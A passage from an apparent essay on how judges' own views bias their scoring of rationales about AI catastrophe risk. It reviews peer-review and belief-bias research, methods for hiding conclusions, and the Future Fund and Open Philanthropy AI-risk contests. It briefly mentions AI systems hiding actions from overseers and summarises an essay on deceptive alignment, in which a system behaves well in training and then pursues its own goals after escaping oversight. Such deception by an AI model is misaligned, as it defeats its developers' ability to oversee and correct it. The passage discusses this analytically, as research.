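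Two further groups of referees read manuscripts with ambiguous results. The discussion section concluded that rewards did no harm in one group's version and that they did harm in the other's. This is closer to two forecasters drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts, and here the conclusion had no detectable effect. Referees rated the methodology 2.5 in one group and 2.7 in the other. They may have responded to the data and ignored the writer's interpretation, which would be encouraging for anyone grading rationales. But the average recommendations were only 0.5 and 1.4 out of 6, which left little room for the conclusion to lower them further.

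A larger trial in medicine had a similar result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, reports that Emerson and colleagues sent a manuscript to 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. One version had a positive finding and the other found no difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment on reviewers for a psychology conference, which also suggested that they favour positive results.

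Reviewers may prefer positive findings because they find null results dull, whatever they believe about the treatment. Mahoney's experiment mostly avoids this problem because its two main versions reported equally large differences between the groups of children and differed only in which group did better. In a contest on AI risk, however, the low-risk rationales argue that nothing dramatic will happen. Judges from both camps could mark them down for being less interesting, and an organiser might wrongly conclude that the panel was full of judges concerned about AI risk.

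Researchers' opinions can also affect the work they submit for review. PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results* describes a study by Breznau and Borjas of research teams that had analysed the same data on a question about immigration. The link between ideology and results was statistically significant in nearly 88% of the 883 statistical models the two researchers used to test it. Other participants had reviewed each team's research design without knowing who was on the team, and strongly ideological teams on either side did poorly in those reviews. So the reviewers may have noticed flaws in the designs without knowing the teams' ideology.

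### Clever people and their own side

Intelligence seems to do little to protect judges from belief bias when nobody asks them to set their opinions aside. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had university students rate arguments about abortion and about lowering the drinking age. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equal in quality. The students strongly favoured arguments for their own side, and those with higher cognitive ability did so just as much as the rest. Stanovich and West also examined 15 other issues on which people's beliefs followed their habits or loyalties. For example, smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was not smaller in the more able half of the sample on any of the 15 issues.

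In another experiment, some students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Again, the more intelligent students were no less biased. Each student saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to ask whether they would have answered differently about the other car. Similarly, a judge who reads rationales one at a time has little to prompt the same question.

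Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments, some with welcome results and some with unwelcome ones. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both, but they were still harder on the unwelcome results, to the same degree as everyone else.

More intelligent people do show less belief bias on syllogisms when the instructions tell them to assume that the premises are true, however false they seem, and to decide only whether the conclusion follows. In one typical problem, the premises are that everything that is smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. Stanovich and West's explanation is that setting a belief aside takes mental effort, and that able people are better at it but don't attempt it unless told to.

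The explanation is plausible, but comparing syllogisms with arguments about abortion doesn't test it well, because the tasks differ in more than their instructions. A syllogism has a right answer, while "good argument" is vague. A better test would have people rate the same arguments with and without the instruction. Most participants were also university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which makes any effect of ability harder to find.

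An explicit instruction alone is also not enough to protect a judge. Edwards and Smith gave one to their students, and Gampa and colleagues gave one to their participants, but both groups still favoured arguments they agreed with.

This suggests that a rubric for AI rationales should state that the judge's own probability of catastrophe must not affect the score. If judges rate only how "useful" a rationale is, as they did for the geopolitical forecasts, even a brilliant judge has no reason to set aside an opinion that seems relevant to usefulness. Stating the rule can help able judges set that opinion aside, though some bias will probably remain.

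### Training and better instructions

Training in statistics or logic gives judges more ways to find faults, but they may use it mainly on conclusions they doubt. Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning about*, interviewed ten students who had shown on a final exam that they understood hypothesis testing. None brought up experimental design when discussing a heart drug or a diet, but many looked for design flaws when discussing an experiment on extrasensory perception.

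Believers and disbelievers in extrasensory perception both criticised the experiment's method when a result went against their beliefs. The experiment had found an effect when people tried to transmit film clips but none when they tried to transmit still pictures. Two students who believed in extrasensory perception blamed the lack of an effect with still pictures on the use of untrained participants. Students who disbelieved in it objected that participants had chosen from only four possible targets, and one suggested thirty. Kaplan calculated that with thirty targets, a success rate of about 6% could have been just as statistically significant. Some students wanted at least 45% before they would believe the result, so meeting the objection would probably not have changed their minds. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, and the experiment on extrasensory perception differed from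 the others in more than believability. But a judge who gives a rationale a low score may likewise raise a technical objection that is correct but isn't the reason for the score.

The wording of an instruction can affect whether it reduces bias. In the 1980s, Lord and his colleagues returned to the death-penalty studies that people had rated according to their own opinions. According to MacCoun, asking people to consider how they would have evaluated the same study if it had produced the opposite result removed the bias, but telling them to try to be unbiased did not. In related experiments, people who had to explain why the opposite of their own belief might be true then considered the evidence with less bias.

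The successful instruction specifies what to do, whereas "be unbiased" requires people to correct an error they don't know they are making. The successful instruction also gives people a reason to imagine the other version, which was missing from the experiment with the cars. Lord took the result as a sign that the bias comes from how people think and not from what they want. MacCoun doubts this, because a change in thinking could also counteract a bias that began with what people want.

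The instruction to imagine the opposite result is easy to apply to some parts of a rationale about AI and hard to apply to others. If a rationale cites a survey in which researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%, a sceptical judge can ask whether she would have complained about the response rate had they put it at 0.01%. The opposite result is harder to imagine for the argument that advanced AI will seek power. She could instead imagine an equally long theoretical argument that AI will be safe and ask whether she would trust it, but this is a larger change than reversing a study's result, and Lord's experiments with students don't show that it works.

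Instructions should also make clear which mistakes a judge is supposed to avoid. MacCoun sets out a standard formula for how probable a claim must be before someone should accept it:

p* = cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

Suppose a concerned judge thinks that dismissing a sound warning is four times as bad as heeding an unsound one. She should accept a high-risk rationale if it is more than 20% likely to be sound. A sceptic who considers the two mistakes equally bad should require 50%. If they both think a rationale is 40% likely to be sound, she will accept it and he will reject it. MacCoun points out that weighing the mistakes differently can justify different verdicts but not different assessments of the evidence. A rubric should therefore have judges rate how strong the case is, and somebody else should decide whether to act on it.

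Organisers might also require judges to justify their scores in writing. People who want to reach a particular conclusion usually still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and sometimes they can't. MacCoun cites an experiment in which caffeine drinkers' understanding of research methods limited how readily they rejected findings that caffeine is dangerous. But he cites other evidence that jurors' sentiments influence their verdicts more when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of the evidence about AI catastrophe is. Mahoney's referees often wrote several pages, and in one case almost 2,000 words. Even so, a referee who saw welcome results found "little to criticize", while another who saw unwelcome ones complained of so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin.

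Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, propose that affirming people's sense of themselves can reduce biased evaluation, because people who feel secure have less need to defend their opinions. Even if this worked for judges of AI rationales, it would address only bias that comes from defensiveness. A judge who marked a rationale down because they already sincerely believed its conclusion was unlikely would have no reason to change the score.

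### Political experts and superforecasters

A judge's style of thinking may matter more than intelligence or training. Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts and divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. In *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book, Collins describes foxes as more accurate forecasters than hedgehogs and more likely to see the case for opposing outcomes.

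Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after surprising events with the change that Bayes' rule required, given the odds they had placed on the possible outcomes. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs only 19%. If an expert's own odds implied that an unexpected event should raise her probability for a theory from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would move to about 44% and a typical hedgehog to about 28%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. A strong prior doesn't justify these shortfalls, because the calculation already used the experts' own odds.

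These figures show how people revised their beliefs after events, not how they graded other people's arguments, so they don't establish that foxes would make fair judges. Bardolph and Coulson found that students can rate arguments by whether they agree with them and still revise their beliefs in the right direction after reading them. A fox could likewise revise her own beliefs well and still grade unfairly, or the reverse.

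Organisers might want superforecasters on a jury for AI rationales, but the case for them has the same gap. Their records show that they can forecast questions that resolve soon. They probably draw on many perspectives rather than one big theory, and their practice at weighing conflicting evidence may also help them recognise when others have weighed it well. But these are inferences from how they forecast, and their records don't show how well they grade other people's rationales. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes when questions resolve, whereas a judge who is unfair to high-risk rationales may never find out. Mahoney's referees had refereed before, yet they greatly overestimated how well they would agree with one another.

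Superforecasters also have their own priors, and in the 2022 tournament they were typically sceptical of AI catastrophe. If a jury of them agreed that the low-risk rationales were better, that could reflect skill or a shared opinion. Mahoney made the same point about training referees to agree, since referees with the same biases could agree perfectly.

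## Whether hiding the conclusion removes the bias

Organisers can try to hide a rationale's conclusion from judges instead of looking for judges who have no opinions about AI. Many scholarly journals do something similar when they remove authors' names from manuscripts before review. A conclusion is harder to remove than a name because it tends to affect the whole text.

### Author, probability and conclusion

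An organiser can hide who wrote a rationale, the probability it ends with or the side it argues for. These protect against different biases.

| What the organiser hides | Bias this can prevent | What can still affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Favouring famous names, or distrusting writers from the other camp | Everything the rationale argues |
| The stated probability | Marking a rationale down because its number is far from the judge's own | The direction of the argument |
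| The conclusion | Belief bias and myside bias | Any clue to the conclusion in the premises or vocabulary |

In the AI dispute, a judge who sees a well-known name often knows which camp the writer belongs to. *Overview of Peer Review* distinguishes status bias, which favours famous authors from prestigious institutions, from ideological bias, which favours a particular theoretical orientation. Hiding the name can reduce both, but a judge can still recognise the theory behind an argument.

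Hiding the probability mostly helps when several rationales argue in the same direction. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.5% may rate a rationale for 3% more favourably than one for 40%. Without the numbers she might not know which was which, though she would probably still notice that both writers were worried.

### When reviewers can't see the author

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how authors' names affect reviews at a computer science conference. They assigned four reviewers to each paper, two who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not, and analysed the reviews of 500 papers. They used the scores from reviewers who could not see the names as a measure of quality.

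Among papers of equal measured quality, reviewers who could see the names favoured well-known authors and institutions. The odds that they recommended a paper were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university and 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Odds 2.10 times as high would turn a 30% chance of being recommended into a 47% chance.

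The measure of quality was rough, since the scores of two reviewers who could not see the names correlated at only .38. If papers from the big companies were better in ways those scores missed, some of the apparent favouritism was deserved. A study by Okike and colleagues, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, avoided this problem by using a single invented manuscript, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 reviewers who completed a review, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable.

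Names could still be informative. Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, consider an author whose past papers were good 95% of the time. A reviewer whose own judgments are right less often than that would do better to trust the author's record. Ballantyne and Celniker reply that a published record leaves out rejected papers, and that nobody knows when a once-excellent researcher has begun to decline. The first reply is weaker for superforecasters, whose records include their misses, but those records cover only questions that resolve soon.

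In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess 530 conference submissions both with and without the authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors and gave lower ratings to Asian first authors than to white ones. Yet the ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well with and without names. Blinded and unblinded reviews agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because of noise in the reviews.

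This is a good reason to remove the names from AI rationales, but removing them doesn't solve the main problem. Mahoney's referees rated the same methods differently because they had seen different results, and hiding the author would not have changed that.

### A label that made bad arguments look better

Information about a source can also affect judgements of logic. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to read 32 comments on news stories and rate each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The researchers told one group that a human had written the comments and another that an AI had. They told a third group that a human had led the writing with an AI's help, and a fourth that an AI had led with a human's help. They told the last group nothing about the source.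 People had in fact written all the comments with help from an AI.

| What participants heard about the source | Average rating of comments with fallacies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without fallacies got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People told nothing about the source therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, but the gap was only about half a point among those who believed a human had written them. Participants told that a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked the comments less carefully. Three language models rated the same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

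Wolfe and Kurby found that agreeing with a claim makes people more willing to accept both good and bad arguments. The human label instead made it harder for people to tell good arguments from bad ones. If a respected forecaster's name worked the same way, the forecaster's weakest rationales would benefit most.

Nahar and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it would, because they deliberately chose topics that were neither politically charged nor emotional, the label "human" didn't indicate a writer's expertise or camp, and the comments were much shorter than most rationales. But the result does show that a label can distort judgements of logic even when readers have no side to defend.

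### Review before the results are known

Scientific journals have also tried hiding results, which is closer to hiding a rationale's conclusion. Button, Bal and colleagues explain in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (2016) how knowing the result can change a reviewer's opinion of the method. Reviewers may say that a small study that found nothing was too small, but be impressed that an equally small study found an effect despite its size. A judge of AI rationales could likewise accept a small experiment in which a system deceived its overseers but object to the size of an equally small one in which it did not.

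The journal *BMC Psychology* ran a pilot in which reviewers first assessed only a manuscript's rationale and methods. If the journal accepted the manuscript in principle, the same reviewers then saw the results. The journal could reverse its decision only if the results and discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without good reason. Button, Clark and colleagues, in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, report that 14 of the first 50 submissions entered the pilot. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reviews became fairer.

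Some journals go further and review a study's plan before anyone has collected data, a format called the Registered Report. The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers each reviewed one of 29 Registered Reports and a matched conventional paper. The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, with the largest advantage in rigour. However, the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) makes clear that the study was observational, so careful researchers may have been more likely to choose the format. The study also measured the quality of the articles rather than the fairness of the reviewers.

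Mahoney's experiment is more direct evidence about fairness. Referees who saw no results rated the methods about midway between those who saw welcome results and those who saw unwelcome ones. We would expect this if hiding the results removed both the bonus for welcome results and the penalty for unwelcome ones, though the experiment was small.

### Asking judges to guess

A scientific paper usually presents its results in a section of their own, which an editor can cut. Hiding the conclusion of an AI rationale takes more editing, followed by a check that the editing worked:

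1. An editor who will not be a judge removes the author's name, the probability and any sentences that state the conclusion.
2. The editor replaces vocabulary that belongs to one camp. "Doom" and "x-risk" suggest a concerned writer, for example, while "hype" and "science fiction" suggest a sceptical one.
3. The judges score the edited text.
4. Each judge then guesses whether the original rationale argued that the risk was high or low.

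If half the rationales argue for high risk and half for low risk, judges who can't tell them apart should guess correctly about 50% of the time. If they do much better, the blinding has failed. They should guess only after scoring, because asking them beforehand would draw their attention to the conclusion.

The organiser needs plenty of guesses, because judges guessing at random would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time. The organiser should also look at each rationale separately, since an overall figure of 50% could combine one rationale everybody guessed correctly with another everybody got wrong. Wrong guesses can also bias the score. A sceptic who mistakes a low-risk rationale for a high-risk one may mark it down for a conclusion it doesn't reach.

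Attempts to hide authors' identities from reviewers often fail. In one randomised trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies across disciplines in which the success rate ranged from 53% to 79%.

The side that a text takes may be even harder to hide than its author. Crowd workers in two IBM projects read short arguments on controversial topics, marked which side each was on and said whether it was good enough to use in a speech. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, report average agreement (kappa) of 0.69 on the side and 0.1 on the quality. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, report 0.83 and 0.12. These figures suggest that readers recognise an argument's side much more easily than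 they agree on its quality. They don't show how well people can guess a hidden conclusion, because nobody had tried to disguise these arguments.

### Premises that give the conclusion away

The following rationale is invented:

> Frontier labs are racing to build AI systems that can run companies without supervision. In safety tests, some systems have already hidden their actions from their overseers. Nobody has a reliable way to check what a system will do once it has more freedom. Governments usually regulate new technologies only after serious harm. I therefore put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

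An editor following the procedure would delete the last sentence and change "Frontier labs are racing" to "Companies are competing". Almost any judge would still guess that the writer thought the risk was high, because each of the four remaining sentences gives a reason to worry.

Further cuts wouldn't solve this, because removing the points about safety tests and the lack of reliable checks would leave little argument to grade. The editor could add reassuring facts for balance, but judges are supposed to score how well the writer dealt with the other side, and the score would then partly reflect the editor's work.

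The conclusion is easier to hide when a rationale gives considerations on both sides. If the last paragraph were removed, a judge might be unable to tell whether the rationale ended at 1% or 20%. The test would therefore tend to pass balanced rationales and fail one-sided ones. An organiser who accepted only rationales that passed would be favouring balance before the judges scored anything. That may be desirable, but the organiser would need another way to grade the rationales that failed.

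### Scoring each step separately

When judges can guess which side a rationale supports, an organiser can break it into steps and give each step to a different judge, so that no judge sees the whole case. In the invented rationale, one judge would assess the evidence that AI systems have hidden their actions, and another would assess the claim about how governments regulate. Koehler found that agreement affected specific judgements less than general ones, which is a reason to expect some improvement.

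Even when judges score each step of an argument separately, without seeing the conclusion, a single step can reveal which side the argument supports. Most judges would guess that a claim about deceptive AI systems came from an argument that the risk is high. Scoring the steps separately also misses faults in the argument as a whole, such as two steps that rely on the same evidence or an important counter-argument missing from all of them.

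It is also unclear how to combine the scores. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. Averaging the scores would hide this weakness, but multiplying them would penalise writers who set out their reasoning in more detail. Someone would still have to read the whole rationale to decide whether the conclusion needed all five steps.

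### Comparing rationales that reach the same conclusion

Another approach is to let judges see the conclusion but compare only arguments that share it. Toledo and colleagues did this with 14,000 pairs of arguments, matching arguments for the same side, they said, "to reduce bias due to the annotator's opinion". The arguments in each pair were also similar in length, which limited the advantage of longer texts. Crowd workers chose the argument they thought most people would prefer to use in support of that side.

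The workers agreed with one another much more about pairs of arguments than about single arguments, with an average kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.1. A few months later, the researchers had 500 of the pairs judged again, and the new results correlated at 0.81 with the old ones.

Agreement may have risen for reasons other than the arguments' shared conclusion. Comparing two arguments is easier than rating one alone, and the researchers had chosen pairs whose earlier quality scores clearly differed. They did not test pairs with opposite conclusions, so the study can't show how much bias the method removed.

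Deans-Browne and colleagues found that agreeing with a conclusion raises the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. If that holds here, the bias should cancel out when judges compare two arguments with the same conclusion.

In a contest on AI risk, "the same conclusion" would have to mean a similar probability. A judge who puts the risk at 25% may prefer a rationale that ends at 20% to one that ends at 6%, even if the organiser classes both as high-risk. Grouping rationales into narrower probability ranges would reduce this problem but leave fewer to compare in each group. A sceptic might also favour whichever high-risk rationale concedes the most to her view.

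The method also can't show which camp reasons better. An organiser could award one prize for the best high-risk rationale and another for the best low-risk one, but the rankings would give no reason to believe either rationale.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two texts with the same form and opposite conclusions. Overcoming Bias' *Conclusion-Blind Review* proposes using matched pairs in ordinary peer review. Scientists would submit at least two versions of each paper, with opposite conclusions, and reveal which one was real only after a journal had accepted the paper.

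The idea resembles a precaution Riley Newman took when he measured the strength of gravity at short distances. Researchers doing such work can be tempted to keep looking for mistakes until they get the standard number. Newman gave a colleague the exact value of a key parameter and worked with a deliberately inaccurate one. He asked for the exact value only after doing everything he could to reduce errors, and then published whatever result it gave.

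Forecasters would find it harder to write a false version of a rationale, because its facts are often public. A judge who knows the field would notice if a writer reversed the result of a famous safety test. Matched pairs are therefore more useful for testing judges than as a format for contest entries. An organiser could write a pair like this one, with invented figures:

| High-risk version | Low-risk version |
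|---|---|
| In eight of ten earlier cases, governments regulated a dangerous technology only after it had done serious harm. They are treating AI in the same way, so they will probably regulate it too late. | In eight of ten earlier cases, governments regulated a dangerous technology before it had done serious harm. They are treating AI in the same way, so they will probably regulate it in time. |

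The organiser would randomly assign half the judges from each camp to one version and the rest to the other. If concerned judges scored the high-risk version higher and sceptics scored the low-risk version higher, the quality of the reasoning could not explain the split, because the reasoning is the same in both versions. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiment, people split this way over near-identical political texts.

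Judges may also have honest reasons to prefer one version, such as knowing from the history of regulation that a figure in the other is wrong. The organiser should therefore tell judges to accept the stated facts and score only how well they support the conclusion. A judge who still favours her own side's version is not following this instruction, and the difference between her scores for the two versions indicates how far her other scores may be off.

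### Grading the reasons before the number

Hiding the probability also prevents judges from assessing how well the reasons support it, which should be part of the grade. The four worrying claims in the invented rationale might all be true, but nothing in it explains why they lead to 25% rather than 5% or 60%. In Karvetski and colleagues' models, the fit between forecast and reasons helped to predict accuracy. A contest that ignored this fit could reward writers who collect good evidence and then pick a number almost at random.

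Judges can still assess whether the probability follows from the reasons if they score in two stages. They first score the evidence, base rates and treatment of counter-arguments without seeing the probability. The organiser locks these scores, then reveals the probability and asks only whether it follows. Legal investigators have used a similar method, called sequential unmasking, and Ballantyne and Celniker recommend it for peer review. They call information task-irrelevant if it is not good evidence for answering the question at hand, so the same information can become relevant when the question changes. The probability doesn't help a judge decide whether a writer has described a safety test correctly, but the judge needs it to decide whether the writer drew the right conclusion from the test.

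If the premises reveal which side an argument supports, judges can still react to that in the first stage. But they can't mark the evidence down for leading to an estimate of 25%, because they haven't seen that estimate yet.

The second stage remains open to bias, because a sceptic may think that almost no set of reasons justifies 25%. Before revealing the number, the organiser could ask judges to write down the range of probabilities that someone who accepted all the stated reasons could reasonably reach. A judge who wrote 5% to 30% could not narrow the range afterwards, so she would have to accept that 25% fits.

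That range depends partly on where the judge thinks the estimate should start. Forecasters could make this clearer by stating a starting probability and how far each piece of evidence moves it. For example, if a forecaster starts at 5% and argues that the evidence triples the odds, the final estimate should be about 14%, and any judge can check the arithmetic. The organiser would have to hide these figures in the first stage too. The camps would probably still disagree in the second stage about whether 5% was a sensible starting point and whether the evidence tripled the odds.

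An organiser can limit the effect of the bias by giving the second stage less weight. If the fit of the probability counts for 2 points out of 10, a judge's agreement at that stage can't change the total by more than 2 points. Publishing the two scores separately would also let readers ignore the second if they don't trust it.

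## Whether a panel drawn from both camps gives a fair score

Since editing often can't hide which side a rationale takes, an organiser might instead choose judges whose biases cancel out. On a panel with equal numbers from each camp, the concerned judges would favour high-risk rationales and the sceptics would favour low-risk ones. Two prize contests on AI risk instead drew their judges mainly from the organisation offering the prizes, and both published estimates of the risk from within that organisation.

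### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, gave his own probabilities as the starting point. He put the chance at 15% that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential. AGI meant, roughly, AI that could do, for $25 an hour or less, any job a person can do.

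The largest prizes depended on how far an entry moved an estimate. The thresholds for the 15% figure are below, with the corresponding change in the odds.

| New estimate | Prize | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $500,000 | Divided by 2.3 |
| 35% | $500,000 | Multiplied by 3.1 |
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | Divided by more than 5.7 |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | Multiplied by more than 17 |

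An argument for low risk could therefore be weaker than one for high risk and still win. Someone who agreed with the 15% could not win these prizes, but could compete for the $200,000 offered for the best reference work on the question.

A contest like this pays people to disagree with the judges, but that doesn't remove the agreement effect, because a judge who dismisses unwelcome arguments won't change her estimate, however good the arguments are. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that this had been a mistake.

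Beckstead therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters chosen by the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. They would look for entries that deserved a prize but had not received one. For the largest prizes, they could recommend at least $200,000 for one overlooked entrant on each question. He described them as a lay jury of "smart, calibrated, impartial people".

The superforecasters in that year's tournament were typically sceptical of AI catastrophe. A jury with similar views would have been well placed to notice a good sceptical argument that the fund had missed, but less likely to notice a neglected argument for high risk. It would also have read only entries that other people had nominated or heavily upvoted. Most of that voting would have happened on forums where worry about AI is common, so an argument those readers disliked might never have reached the jury.

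Nobody found out how well the arrangement worked, because FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Beckstead wrote in an update that the fund's team had resigned and that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### Whose views the judges should represent

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote essays on when AGI would arrive or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, 2023). All the judges were employees of the organisation, which kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for one person's beliefs. It did publish the range of the judges' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, which ran from about 5% to about 50%.

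The range is wide, but it probably included nobody from the sceptical camp. A judge at 5% who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2070 would put the risk from it at about 2.5%. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of 0.12%, about a twentieth of that.

Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. An argument that halves the odds of catastrophe moves a judge who starts at 50% many more percentage points than one who starts at 5%, so the most worried judges may have rewarded good sceptical essays most. The rules promised blind grading only in the first round, which just removed entries not made in good faith.

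The philosopher David Thorstad asked whether Open Philanthropy would consider a broader panel. He argued that the organisation, like effective altruists in general, had strong and unusual views about AI, and that the contest would be more credible if the judges represented the field as a whole. Other points support his case. Like-minded people who deliberate together can become more extreme, and a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily give most seats to outside specialists. Finding arguments that Open Philanthropy considers compelling is also different from finding arguments that are compelling.

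Jason Schukraft replied for Open Philanthropy that he too worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. If someone with a radically different worldview entered, the judges might miss an excellent point because they were unfamiliar with the entrant's style and standards of argument. The organisers considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to represent the organisation's point of view.

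Schukraft's answer is a good one to the question of who should make the final choice. A funder has to act on its own beliefs, so an essay that impressed outsiders but not the staff would not have served the contest's purpose. If Open Philanthropy had added a social conservative to the panel, for example, an entrant might have won by appealing to values that nobody else on the panel shared.

Thorstad's proposal is stronger as a way of choosing which essays the staff should read closely. If employees are likely to miss good arguments in an unfamiliar style, a panel of only employees will sometimes fail to update when it should, which defeats Schukraft's own purpose. Outsiders could have picked some of the 24 or more finalists and left the prizes to the staff. People elsewhere would also have learned more from the results, since an award from employees mainly shows what those employees found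 useful.

### What the six winning essays argued

Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. Six won prizes of $25,000 to $50,000.

One of the two first prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI soon. They used a standard equation from economics:

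r = ρ + σg

The formula is r = ρ + σg, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they will die), σ is how much they want to even out their spending over time, and g is economic growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, 2% growth gives a 3% interest rate, and the explosive 30% growth that advanced AI might bring gives 31%. If people expected AI to kill everyone, they would also have little reason to save, and a higher ρ would push the rate up. But the American 30-year rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

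This argument is about when AI will arrive and has little bearing on how dangerous it will be. A rebuttal, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that investors who expect AGI soon can't get rich by betting on it, because by the time the bet paid off they would be either dead or already too rich for the money to matter.

Quintin Pope won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities, and people who expect one often compare it to the rise of humans, whose abilities grew far faster than evolution alone could explain. Pope argued that this happened because humans began to pass on what they learned, whereas most of what earlier animals learned was lost when they died. He argued that AI training has no comparable obstacle whose removal would cause such a leap.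 A critic replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that dismissing evolution on these grounds would mean dismissing most other historical comparisons.

The second prizes went to essays that quantified parts of the risk. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* considers whether a system with the wrong goals would behave well during training so that it could pursue them after escaping oversight. To do this, the system would need long-term goals and an awareness that it was in training. Wheaton argued that it would normally learn what its developers wanted before it acquired long-term goals, so training would point it towards the right ones. His 1% figure leaves out systems that become manipulative in other ways, such as by exploiting flaws in how developers reward them, so it is not an estimate of the whole risk.

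Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected comparison classes for superhuman AI, including newly arrived intelligent species, earlier inventions and defective products. Depending on how he combined them, the average chance of human extinction by 2070 was 0.03% to 4%. But the average share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control was 16% to 26%. He concluded that the comparisons gave a non-speculative reason for concern, so counting his essay as simply sceptical would be misleading.

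Michael Cohen won one of the two third prizes for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Bates won the other for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which he had begun for the Future Fund contest. He treated catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen, and surveyed 42 people about the probability of each. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, close to the Future Fund's figure. After modelling the uncertainty in each step, he put his best estimate at 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

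A smaller invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose catastrophe takes two independent steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The four equally likely combinations give a risk of 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four cases, but the average is 25%. A judge could learn from Bates's point about uncertainty and still think we should act on the 25% figure rather than the 9%.

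### Why these winners don't settle whether the judges were biased

Most of the winning essays make catastrophe look less likely, or AGI further away, than many of the judges seem to have believed. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. Judges who only rewarded agreement would not have made these choices. Schukraft said the judges sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected.

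But the contest was for essays that would change the judges' minds, and an essay repeating what they already believed was unlikely to do that. In a comment on the results, Schukraft wrote that the organisers had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the staff. He added that the winners together had not changed the judges' views very much.

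It would help to know what the losing essays argued. If 100 of the 135 entries had argued for low risk, six winners picked at random would have included four or five of those essays on average. The judges could then have been harder on essays arguing for low risk than on the others and still have chosen them as most of the winners.

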